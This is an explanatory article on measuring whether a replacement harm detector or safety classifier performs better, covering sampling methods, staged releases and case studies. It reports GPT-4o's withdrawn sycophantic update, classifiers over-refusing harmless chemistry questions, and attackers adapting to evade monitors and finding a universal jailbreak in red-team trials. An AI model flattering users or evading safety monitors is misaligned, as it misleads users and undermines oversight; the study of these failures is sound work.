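Another shortcut borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and see what share of the next catch is marked. Here, the candidate flags 86 of the 90 harmful messages that the incumbent caught, or 95.6%. The shortcut assumes, without testing it, that the candidate catches the same share of all harmful messages. On that assumption, its 93 catches imply a total of 97.3, and the two detectors together miss about one harmful message every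 three days.

In the example, the detectors really miss three messages a day, nine times as many as estimated. The method assumes that the detectors' errors are unrelated, but when one detector misses a message, the other is usually more likely than average to miss it too. The estimate therefore probably makes both detectors look better than they are.

Operators often rely on invented examples instead of live traffic. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and pupils, reconfigured 21 automated evaluators that check its chatbots' output. Most flags had been false positives. The company softened the evaluators' instructions, chose a model for each one and required several runs to agree before raising a flag. Precision rose from 0.6% to 49%, and the number of confirmed false flags fell by 99%.

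Higher precision alone doesn't show that the new evaluators find as many real failures. If both figures describe the same traffic, about 6 of every 1,000 old flags were correct, compared with about 10 of the roughly 20 flags that replaced them. Because the percentages are rounded, they fit both this gain and a loss of more than a quarter of the correct flags. To check that the evaluators still caught the worst failures, the company tested them on a synthetic set, and all 21 caught every failure in it. This rules out a large drop in detection for the failures that its staff thought of, but gives no information about others.

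### Sampling by score

Reviewers don't have to label every disagreement. A message that scored just above the incumbent's threshold is less likely to be harmful than one that scored near the top, so it makes sense to label a larger share of the high scorers. The operator then has to undo the imbalance by reweighting, as in the method for estimating prevalence mentioned earlier:

estimated number of harmful messages = sum of 1 ÷ (chance of selection), over the harmful messages found

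If a message had a one in ten chance of selection, it stands for ten like it.

Over ten days, the incumbent alone flags about 25,900 messages, of which 40 are harmful. Suppose the top tenth by score contains 30 of the 40. Reviewers label all 2,590 messages in the top tenth and a random tenth of the others. On average, they find 30 harmful messages in the top tenth, which count once each, and one among the others, which counts ten times, for the correct total of 40. The standard error is 9.5 messages, compared with 13 if reviewers labelled the same number of messages chosen at random without regard to score.

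If reviewers also label all the messages that only the candidate flagged, they need about 10,900 labels instead of 31,800. But the smaller number has a cost:

| Method | Labels | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Label every disagreement, 10 days | 31,800 | 82% |
| Sample by score, 10 days | 10,900 | 56% |
| Same number of labels, ignoring score, 10 days | 10,900 | 43% |
| Sample by score, 20 days | 21,700 | 85% |

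The last row is the best value because traffic costs almost nothing compared with labels. An operator that isn't in a hurry should run the shadow test longer and label a smaller share of the traffic.

Sampling by score helps much less with messages that neither detector flagged. Suppose 10,000 of them each day score just below a threshold and contain two of the three harmful ones, while the remaining 984,317 contain the third. If reviewers label 5,000 from each part, a harmful message from the first part counts as two and one from the second counts as 197. On nearly all days they will find nothing in the second part and the estimate will be close to two, but on the rare day they find the third message, it will jump to about 200. The upper bound for the second part is also worse than before, at about 590 messages a day, because that part gets only half the labels.

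*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* shows how unstable such estimates can be. Its simulation had 5,000 participants. Of the 2,500 with test results below the median, 99 had the disease. In each run, only about 50 of those 2,500 had the definitive test, so each one stood for about 50 people. Across five runs with the same test and the same patients, the number of diseased people found in this small group varied from zero to four. The corrected AUROC varied from 0.55, barely better than guessing, to 0.85, which many doctors would consider good.

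Reviewers can use scores to find messages that a detector nearly flagged, but not harmful messages to which both detectors give very low scores, such as one in a code that neither detector was trained on.

### A few human labels correcting many machine labels

A language model can label every disagreement cheaply, but its mistakes become part of the result. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tested treating a model's labels as correct in several applications, and the resulting confidence interval missed the true value in every one.

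Prediction-powered inference also has people label a small random sample. PPI++, described earlier, is a version of this method. It starts from the human-labelled share and adds λ times the difference between the machine's share in the large sample and its share in the small one. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that this estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine's labels are biased. Both samples must be drawn at random from the same group of messages.

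Take 10,000 messages that only the candidate flagged, which is about 17 days' worth. People label 1,000 and find 12 harmful, or 1.2%. The machine marks 34 of the same 1,000 as harmful (3.4%) and 279 of the other 9,000 (3.1%). With λ at 0.3, the estimate is

1.2% + 0.3 × (3.1% − 3.4%) = 1.11%

The machine marked a slightly higher share of messages in the human-labeled sample than elsewhere, which suggests that this sample happened to contain slightly more harm than usual. The formula therefore lowers the human estimate a little.

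The choice of λ matters a lot when harm is rare. Suppose the machine labeller has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The standard error is 0.34 percentage points with human labels alone and 0.29 with λ at 0.3, an improvement equivalent to adding about 380 human labels. With λ at 1, the standard error rises to 0.49, so the operator would do better to use human labels alone. The error rises because about two-thirds of the machine's flags are false, and giving them full weight adds more noise than it removes.

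With the best λ and a very large number of machine labels, the number of human labels needed falls to

n × (1 − ρ²)

where n is the number needed without the machine and ρ is the correlation between human and machine labels. If harm is rare, ρ² is roughly the machine's precision multiplied by its recall. In this example that is 35% × 90%, so the most it could save is about 31% of the human labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides sample-size formulas for the case where the number of machine-labelled items is already fixed, as it is when a shadow run has finished. If the machine's labels are uninformative, its formulas reduce to the ordinary ones.

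The saving is almost zero for messages that neither detector flagged. Even a labeller with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of only 0.1% would mark about 997 of them a day, and fewer than three of those marks would be correct. Its precision is under 0.3%, so it would save about one human label in 400.

Such a labeller is more useful as a search tool. A reviewer can check all 997 messages in a working day and will usually find two or three harmful ones that both detectors missed. Each one raises the known total and so lowers the highest recall either detector could have. An unsuccessful search doesn't raise the lowest possible recall, though, because the labeller may overlook the same messages as the detectors.

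*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) combines machine labels with selective sampling. The method can use several labelling models with different costs, and it sends each item only to the models that are worth their cost. It then selects items for human labelling more often where the models leave more uncertainty, and reweights the results. An operator with one cheap labeller and one expensive one could use the same approach.

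### OpenAI's abuse-image classifier

In November 2026 OpenAI released a new detector for images of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated ones. OpenAI compared it with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that the new detector would flag 48% fewer images but find roughly the same number of abusive ones, so each flag would be about twice as likely to be correct.

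A shadow run can provide figures like these. If the detector makes 52% as many flags and finds the same number of abusive images, its precision must be 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.92, times as high. The doubling of precision follows from the other two figures, so it isn't additional evidence for them.

The 48% figure is probably the most reliable of the three, because counting flags requires no labels. The important claim for children's safety is "roughly the same number", and its strength depends on how many abusive images the test contained and how often the two detectors disagreed about them. Newsroom America reports neither of these numbers, nor any confidence intervals.

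Suppose each detector found 100 abusive images, including 10 that the other missed. The 95% interval for the difference in images found would run from about 9 fewer to 9 more, so the new detector might find 9% fewer abusive images than the old one. If each had found 10,000, with the same rate of disagreement, the interval would extend less than 1% in either direction. In both cases the new detector misses a tenth of the images the old one found, and an operator would want to know what the missed images have in common.

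Three partner companies also tested the detector:

| Partner | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images | Precision above a high threshold |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to action |
| SafetyKit | The detector caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | Recall on one kind of content |

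The results measure different things, so the difference between 72% and one in four doesn't mean the detector worked worse at invideo AI. That company may have chosen a lower threshold, had less abuse on its service or banned people only for clear violations. Newsroom America doesn't report the number of cases for any partner. If fal's figure came from 50 flags, its interval would run from 58% to 83%, and if it came from 500, from 68% to 76%. None of the three results compares the new detector with an older one, so they are evidence about whether the new one is good enough, but not about whether it is better.

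OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, which describes how a model was built and how well it works. Earlier that year, François and colleagues had complained that makers of these detectors publish almost nothing about their errors. ROOST, which makes free safety software and built the detector into one of its products, calls this the first model card for such a detector (*More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*, 2026). According to ROOST, the card explains why precision on a held-out test set can differ greatly from precision on live traffic. The card also reports weaker results for images of the youngest children and notes that nobody has tested the detector on video.

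In the most troubling result, the detector caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups on the model card. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out this gap in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* and warn that, if the test set reflects real cases, abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected.

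Rodriguez and colleagues quote these percentages without the number of images behind them, but the difference still seems unlikely to be due to chance. If 61.3% is a plain share of images, the smallest test that could produce it is 19 out of 31, and the smallest that could produce 84.5% is 49 out of 58. Even with so few images, the difference would be statistically significant if the images were independent. They may not be, because OpenAI's evaluation data came from past cases held by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and one case can include many similar pictures of the same child. The operator of a detector like this should therefore count cases as well as images.

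The live comparison alone couldn't have revealed this gap, because it could show whether the new detector found more or fewer images of Black children than the old one, but not what share of those images both missed. To measure that share, OpenAI needed a collection of known abuse images, which most companies can't legally possess.

The 61.3% doesn't show whether the replacement made things better or worse for Black children, because there is no matching figure for the old detector. Recall for this group could have fallen even if the overall totals were similar. For example, if one abusive image in ten is tagged as Black and the old detector caught 75% of those, a 1.5-point rise in recall on all other images would offset a drop to 61.3%. An operator could check for this in a shadow run by counting the disagreements separately for each group, although the check would need many more disagreements.

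### When the reference is another classifier

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) described a new way for Anthropic to detect misuse of Claude. After each reply, the system adds a short hidden instruction to ask Claude whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. The check takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation.

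On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that "a stronger prompted classifier" flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%. The 78% and 94% figures measure agreement with another detector, which can differ greatly from recall no matter how many conversations Anthropic tested.

In a hypothetical sample that includes 1,000 harmful conversations, the stronger classifier flags 800 of them along with 200 harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000 conversations that the stronger classifier flagged, so the agreement is 78%. Its true recall could still be anywhere from 58% to 98%. Recall is 58% if the 780 include all 200 harmless conversations and self-assessment misses every harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed. It is 98% if the 780 are all harmful and self-assessment also catches the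 200 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed.

The false-positive rate has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. If the reference classifier had also missed it, the test would have counted those detections as false positives.

Agreement can also be high because one classifier learned from the other. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), says that Anthropic trained Claude's self-assessment on examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and later rewarded Claude for giving priority scores close to that model's. If the reference classifier was the same model or a closely related one, the 78% and 94% partly measure how well Claude learned to imitate it, including its mistakes. 凤凰网 also reports that the share of violations caught rose from about 16% with the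 smallest of four models to 96% with the largest. Larger models may be better at recognising harm or just at predicting the reference classifier's output.

An operator replacing a detector should be especially careful not to use the incumbent as the reference. In the running example, the candidate flags 2,500 of the 5,090 messages the incumbent flags. Scored against the incumbent, the candidate would have a recall of 49%, while the incumbent would have a perfect score by definition. But most of the candidate's supposed misses are harmless messages. Agreement between the two detectors can still be useful for choosing which messages people should label.

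A shadow run can't measure how attackers adapt once a detector starts blocking messages. They can tell what triggered a block and try a different wording, but they learn nothing when the system only records a flag. Self-assessment therefore runs in the background, much like a permanent shadow run. According to 凤凰网, using it to block messages in real time reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%.

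Attackers also get no feedback from the candidate during a shadow run, though they have had months or years to learn what gets past the incumbent. Suppose the candidate alone flags seven harmful messages a day, the incumbent alone flags four, and five of the candidate's seven come from people who have found wordings that the incumbent misses. If those people adapt just as well to the candidate after the switch, it will keep only two of its seven exclusive catches and still miss the incumbent's four. It will then catch two fewer harmful messages a day than the incumbent would have, instead of the three more measured in the shadow run.

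## Evidence after the switch: staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, the operator lets the candidate act on a random share of traffic while the incumbent handles the rest. Unlike a shadow run, a staged release shows how people react to the candidate's verdicts. Software companies call a small trial of this kind a canary test. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a canary test as a controlled experiment that blocks a new version if that version performs significantly worse. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) proposes a framework in which each stage exposes a larger share of users than the last, until everyone has the new version.

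The operator should randomly assign users, rather than individual messages, to detectors. Otherwise, someone whose threat the incumbent blocks can send it again and hope it reaches the candidate. With an even split, a message that only one detector catches has a 94% chance of getting through within four tries.

### An hour for false flags, a month for misses

In the running example, detecting the fall in the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.3% requires about 15,600 harmless messages per arm, as calculated earlier (an arm is the share of traffic that one detector handles). With traffic split evenly, that takes 45 minutes. The operator can count flags without labeling any messages, because nearly all flags are false.

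For the same reason, the number of flags depends very little on recall. A candidate that missed every harmful message would flag 0.30% of its traffic instead of 0.31%.

A change in misses takes far longer to detect. The incumbent misses 10 messages per million and the candidate 7. When both rates are this small, the formula for separate samples simplifies to

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (m₁ + m₂) ÷ (m₁ − m₂)²

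where m₁ and m₂ are the two rates of misses per message. This gives about 15 million messages per arm, by which time the operator should expect about 148 misses by the incumbent and 104 by the candidate.

| Share of traffic that goes to the candidate | Time to detect the fall in false flags | Time to detect the fall in misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21 hours | 2.2 years |
| 10% | 2.2 hours | 12 weeks |
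| 50% | 45 minutes | 30 days |

The last column assumes that every miss is discovered some other way, such as through a complaint from the victim. If only one in ten is, the test takes ten months even with a 50/50 split. Some kinds of harm are rarely discovered this way. For example, two people planning an attack together won't report each other's messages.

The operator can get an answer in about ten days by also running the other detector silently in each arm, as in a shadow run. The staged release itself is more useful for finding software faults, delays, appeals from users and changes in attackers' behaviour.

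### Looking at the results every day

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out. During a month-long test, managers will want to check the results every day and act on the first significant difference. With 30 daily checks, two equally good detectors will appear significantly different on at least one day about 28% of the time. The figure would be 79% if the checks were independent, but it is lower because each day's total includes the data from earlier days. If the daily checks continue indefinitely, a false difference is certain to appear eventually.

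Clinical researchers often handle this by scheduling the looks in advance and using a stricter cut-off at each one. Five evenly spaced looks increase the largest sample the test might need by 3% to 23%, depending on how strict the early cut-offs are. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) calls fixed schedules "typically infeasible" for online experiments. But an operator that reviews its known misses once a week could probably keep to a fixed schedule.

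Confidence sequences don't require a fixed schedule for analyzing the data. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and in at least 95% of repeated experiments every interval in the series contains the true value. According to *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), an experimenter who uses one can stop at any time for any reason, or collect more data than planned.

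A test of this kind is easy to construct for misses. At an even split, if the two detectors are equally good, each miss that comes to light is equally likely to come from either arm, like a toss of a fair coin. After n misses, a of them from the candidate's arm, the operator calculates

M = 2ⁿ ÷ ((n + 1) × C(n, a))

where C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a items from n. M compares two explanations of the data. One is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and the other is a fair coin. M starts at 1. If the coin is fair, the average value of M after the next toss always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. An operator who acts only when M reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, however often it looks. Repeating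 the calculation for every possible bias, and keeping the biases for which M stays below 20, gives a confidence sequence.

This test requires stronger evidence than a test with a single planned look. After 30 misses, a single-look test would call a split of 21 to 9 significant, but M doesn't reach 20 until the split is 24 to 6. To detect a change from 10 misses per million to 7 with 80% power, this version needs up to about 2.3 times as many messages as a single-look test. A version tuned to the expected sample size needs up to about 1.9 times as many, or 28 million per arm. With messages split evenly between the arms, the tuned version raises the maximum length of the test from 30 days to 57, although more than half of such tests would finish within 35. For false flags, the extra time is only about 40 minutes.

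*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that statistical tests that stay valid no matter how often the results are checked have found bugs and performance problems in new software at Netflix. The tests can also stop a bad release automatically, so developers don't have to watch it.

### Deciding in advance when to go back

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after users complained. A rollback rule sets the conditions for such a step before the release begins. It specifies what the operator will measure, how much deterioration is too much, how the test allows for repeated looks, and who will restore which version. At an even split in the running example, the conditions might be:

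| What the operator watches | When it returns to the incumbent |
|---|---|
| Share of the candidate's traffic that it flags | The whole confidence sequence interval is above 0.6% |
| 1,000 known harmful messages sent through the live system every hour | The candidate misses more than 20 that it caught before release |
| Misses that come to light | M reaches 20, with most of the misses in the candidate's arm |
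| Time | After 60 days, the test still hasn't ruled out a loss of recall larger than the margin |

The first two conditions detect software faults and surges in false flags within hours, but the third is slow. If the candidate's recall on live traffic is 80%, it might miss ten harmful messages a day in its half of the traffic while the incumbent misses five in the other half. In that case, the third condition would need about ten days to have an 80% chance of triggering. By then, the candidate would have let through about 50 more harmful messages than the incumbent would have. If only one miss in ten is discovered, the delay would be more than three months.

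Switching back to the incumbent is often easy, so an operator may reasonably accept more false alarms. Switching back when M reaches 10 instead of 20 raises the maximum risk of a false alarm from 5% to 10%.

The last condition matters because a lack of alarms is weak evidence that the candidate is safe. Spotify's *Number of guardrail metrics* explains that a new version must pass a non-inferiority test on each measure that has a margin, while a measure without a margin can stop the release only by getting significantly worse. Spotify doesn't currently set a target power for the decision to abort, and because it corrects for multiple tests, adding measures makes each real deterioration harder to detect. An operator should therefore give recall a margin and require the candidate to pass the non-inferiority test.

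*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely studied staged release for models whose traffic is changing. The change in traffic that leads a company to retrain a model may also corrupt the new version. The paper treats rollback margins and the length of the comparison as things to test rather than set by custom. Rolling back helps only if the old detector still works on current traffic.

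### Traffic changes and attackers adapt

A confidence interval describes only the traffic that the sample came from. Suppose a test before the switch puts the candidate's recall at 93%, with an interval of 91% to 94%. Six months later, a fifth of harmful messages use a new wording, and the candidate catches only 40% of those, so its overall recall is now about 82%, far below the interval. The daily number of flags falls by about 11 out of 3,100, which is hard to notice because chance alone often moves it by 50 or more.

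If a detector's accuracy drops from 95% to 80%, the drop isn't visible until labels arrive. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) warns that this may take days or weeks. The paper proposes comparing the distribution of recent scores with a reference distribution and raising an alarm when the gap is too large. The alarm shows that the traffic has changed, but it doesn't establish whether the detector is making more errors. The paper's tests were easier than real monitoring because most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless. When only 0.01% of messages are harmful, even a large change in the harmful ones barely affects the overall score distribution.

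A classifier's scores are particularly unhelpful for finding the harmful items it misses. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which tests a way to monitor and repair safety classifiers, these items tended to have confident "safe" verdicts. The researchers simulated drift by adding one new category of harm at a time to recorded traffic, and they caution that nobody has tested the method on drift in a live service.

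Sometimes the operator causes the change by updating the chatbot's underlying model. Some detectors work from embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents text. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that such detectors could collapse when the embeddings shifted by only 1% to 2%, and recommends retraining them every time the underlying model changes. The shifts were artificial, but the researchers think real updates could be worse. Such a detector therefore needs a new test after every update to the chatbot, even if the detector itself hasn't changed.

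A small first stage also reveals little about how attackers will adapt. As in a shadow run, nearly all attackers are still testing their attacks against the incumbent, and most start learning the candidate's weaknesses only after the full switch, when the random comparison has usually ended. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware detectors, found that keeping up with ordinary change and resisting attackers were largely separate tasks, and that no earlier method improved both over three years.

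The operator can keep comparing the two classifiers after the switch by leaving a random 5% of users on the incumbent. If an election brings more threats, both groups will receive them, so the operator won't blame the candidate for the increase in harm. But the comparison gradually becomes unfair to the candidate, because attackers now practise mostly against it.

Without a second arm for comparison, the operator can only follow misses over time. If every miss were discovered, a rise from 7 a day to 10 would be detectable in about a week. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) gives intervals for event rates that change over time, using only the time of each event. But a rise from 7 to 10 could come from lower recall or from 43% more harmful messages. To tell which, the operator needs to keep collecting new harmful examples and measuring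 recall on them.

### The FDA's change control plans

The most developed official procedure for updating a detector in use comes from medicine. Makers of medical AI in the US usually need the FDA's permission to change a device significantly. If the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan for the device, the manufacturer can make the changes specified in the plan without applying again. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects.

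The FDA's December 2024 edition says what the manufacturer should decide in advance, including the source of the test data, the performance measures, the statistical tests and the criteria for accepting an update. Developers must not have access to the test data while they work on the model. The manufacturer should compare each update with both the original device and the latest version, which guards against small losses that build up over several replacements. If an update fails for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the update.

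One of the guidance's hypothetical examples closely resembles the replacement of a harm detector. A company makes software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, and wants to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms. Under the plan, the new version must have a significantly lower false-alarm rate, and its sensitivity must not fall below the original's by more than the non-inferiority margin. If the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, the company needs new permission to advertise that ability, because the plan didn't cover it.

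The 2024 edition doesn't prescribe a sample size, and its example gives the sensitivity and margin only as y% and z%. Its questions for the manufacturer include "How will the sample size be determined?" Others cover whether there will be a plan for rolling back an update and whether errors in the reference labels are related to the device's own errors. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), written by an international group of regulators, calls for acceptance criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound, suited to the risk and clinically meaningful. It leaves each country to apply these principles under its own rules.

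The guidance is not binding, but a plan has legal force once the FDA has authorised it. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the law generally treats the device as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it. Operators of harm detectors can write similar plans, but no regulator will hold them to the margin they chose. They also need to plan for attackers who deliberately try to evade the detector, which patients don't do with a medical monitor.

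Only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had such a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use has been a draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is one of the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

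## Cases in which an early result was overturned

A detector can pass its tests and still perform poorly once many people use it. The early result may have been due to chance, the sample may not have resembled real use, the tests may not have measured what later went wrong, or people may have adapted to the detector. A larger sample reduces only the errors due to chance. In several well-known cases from AI and medicine, the later evidence is compatible with the early result.

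### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers detect harmful content. They are trained on examples that a model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, and are meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, each a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field.

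*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

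The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. In the running example, that would mean about 440,000 refusals a day, compared with about 5,000 for the incumbent. The red team's result therefore applied to a detector too strict for ordinary use. Nobody overturned that result, since the researchers had made the prototype strict on purpose and reported the refusals themselves.

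### Nineteen extra refusals

Anthropic then built a less strict version, with rules that covered only chemical weapons. On about 10,000 synthetic attacks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes this rise as not statistically significant.

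That description depends on how the two systems were compared. A classifier placed on top of a model can add refusals but can't remove any. If Anthropic scored the same replies with and without the classifier, all 19 conversations with differing results changed in the same direction, which would happen by chance about four times in a million. The rise is then clearly real, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.24 to 0.59 percentage points.

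Anthropic instead calculates its error bars by treating each system's refusal rate as a separate proportion. On that basis, a rise of 0.38 points isn't significant if the unguarded model already refused more than about 0.8% of conversations. If it refused 1%, the interval for the rise would run from about −0.05 to 0.8 points. Here too, a non-significant result doesn't show that there were no extra refusals.

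The choice of conversations and rules made a much larger difference than chance:

| What the classifiers screened | Harmless items refused |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Claude.ai traffic, with rules covering all four kinds of weapon | about 1.74% |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations from real chatbot users | 3.4 points more than without classifiers |
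| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level exam | 26.05% |

The interval for the chemistry conversations is about 2.4 to 4.7 points, far above the interval for random traffic. A chemist would therefore get roughly nine times as many extra refusals as the average user. The random sample was unlikely to reveal this because, if 1% of conversations were about chemistry, it would have contained only about 50 of them, with one or two extra refusals.

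Sharma and colleagues published all these figures, and the 0.38-point figure was correct for average users under one set of rules. Readers who quote it alone may apply it to other users and rules.

### One universal jailbreak among 339 attackers

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude for a week. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 people who passed at least one question, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours trying. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

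The prototype's result of no successes among 183 people is compatible with the later result of one among 339, though the later result looks like a reversal. Counting each person as one campaign, 183 failures give a 95% upper bound of 1.6% on the chance that another such person succeeds. The later success rate, 0.3%, is below that bound. If 0.3% were the true chance, a red team of 183 people would find nothing 58% of the time.

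The public trial also used different questions from the earlier test, and an automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough to count. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no such grader. The company left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could normally update them and investigate users who kept triggering them.

The success rate also depends on who counts as an attacker. It is 1 in 13,960 if everyone who tried the system counts, or 1 in 339 under a narrower count. If Anthropic had planned a five-day trial instead of a seven-day one, it would have reported that nobody passed all eight questions.

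### An 87% drop or a 32% drop

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. In a shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic called this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%.

The two figures come from different models' traffic and different rules. One is a rise in refusals across 5,000 conversations, and the other is the share of a month's queries that the new classifiers flagged. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems in their own paper and reported a refusal rate of 0.073% for the previous generation, which makes the drop 32%.

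Sampling error can't account for the gap between 87% and 32%. Across the interval for the original 0.38 points, the drop would be between 79% and 92%. The month of live traffic probably left little uncertainty about the new rate, since a million queries would contain about 500 flags and give an interval of roughly 0.046% to 0.055%. Narrow intervals for the two rates don't make them comparable if they measure different things.

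The same paper compares how well the four systems resisted attack. One intermediate design, the exchange classifier, reads each reply together with the request. The other, the two-stage cascade, uses a cheap classifier to decide which exchanges a stronger one should check. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful answers to more than five of eight questions. The intervals here treat those counts as random events:

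| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries (95% interval) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10 to 32) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1 to 32) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (3 to 21) | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. Even if the final system were no more robust than the previous generation, there would be about a 15% chance that it had at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems. The real uncertainty is larger, because queries from one attacker aren't independent. The final system also refused more traffic than either intermediate design, so its clearest advantage over them is that it uses much less compute.

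A footnote in the paper reports a reversal. Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the program found one for the same system after substantial effort. More participants like those in the program might have found one eventually, but the lack of a jailbreak in the program was weak evidence of what experts could do.

Red teamers spent 1,736 hours testing the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The history of the cascade is a good reason to conclude only that these testers did not find one, not that none exists.

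### GPT-4o and the users who liked it

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to the chat model GPT-4o passed the company's checks and then had to be withdrawn. The checks were much like those an operator might run on a new safety classifier. Staff ran offline tests, experts tried the updated model, and a small share of users received it in a randomised trial.

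The offline tests of a new version of GPT‑4o generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it on Thursday and Friday, April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. They changed its instructions that night and on Monday began a return to the old version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

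OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. The user trial recorded thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how people used the product. People often like replies that agree with them, so these measures could improve as sycophancy got worse.

A larger trial would have made the mistake look more convincing. If 52% of users preferred the sycophantic version, a trial with 1,000 users would give a confidence interval of about 49% to 55%, and a cautious manager might wait. With 100,000 users, the interval would be 51.7% to 52.3%, which would look like proof of an improvement.

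Harm detectors can have the same problem. If an operator judges a detector by how many users appeal a block, a candidate that misses more harm may look better, because people whose threats get through don't appeal.

OpenAI had also tested several of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. An operator who changes a detector's training data, threshold and software at once therefore has to test the combination, even if every part passed on its own. One of OpenAI's changes also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, so the trial partly measured what training had already rewarded.

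OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over experts' doubts even when the test results look good. This may seem to conflict with fixing the criteria in advance, since a manager could use vague doubts to reject any result. Allowing such doubts to delay a release, but never to excuse a failed test, could limit the conflict.

### Under 5% of sessions

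Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier fired, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In its announcement, the company wrote that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, based on "early data", but gave no sample size.

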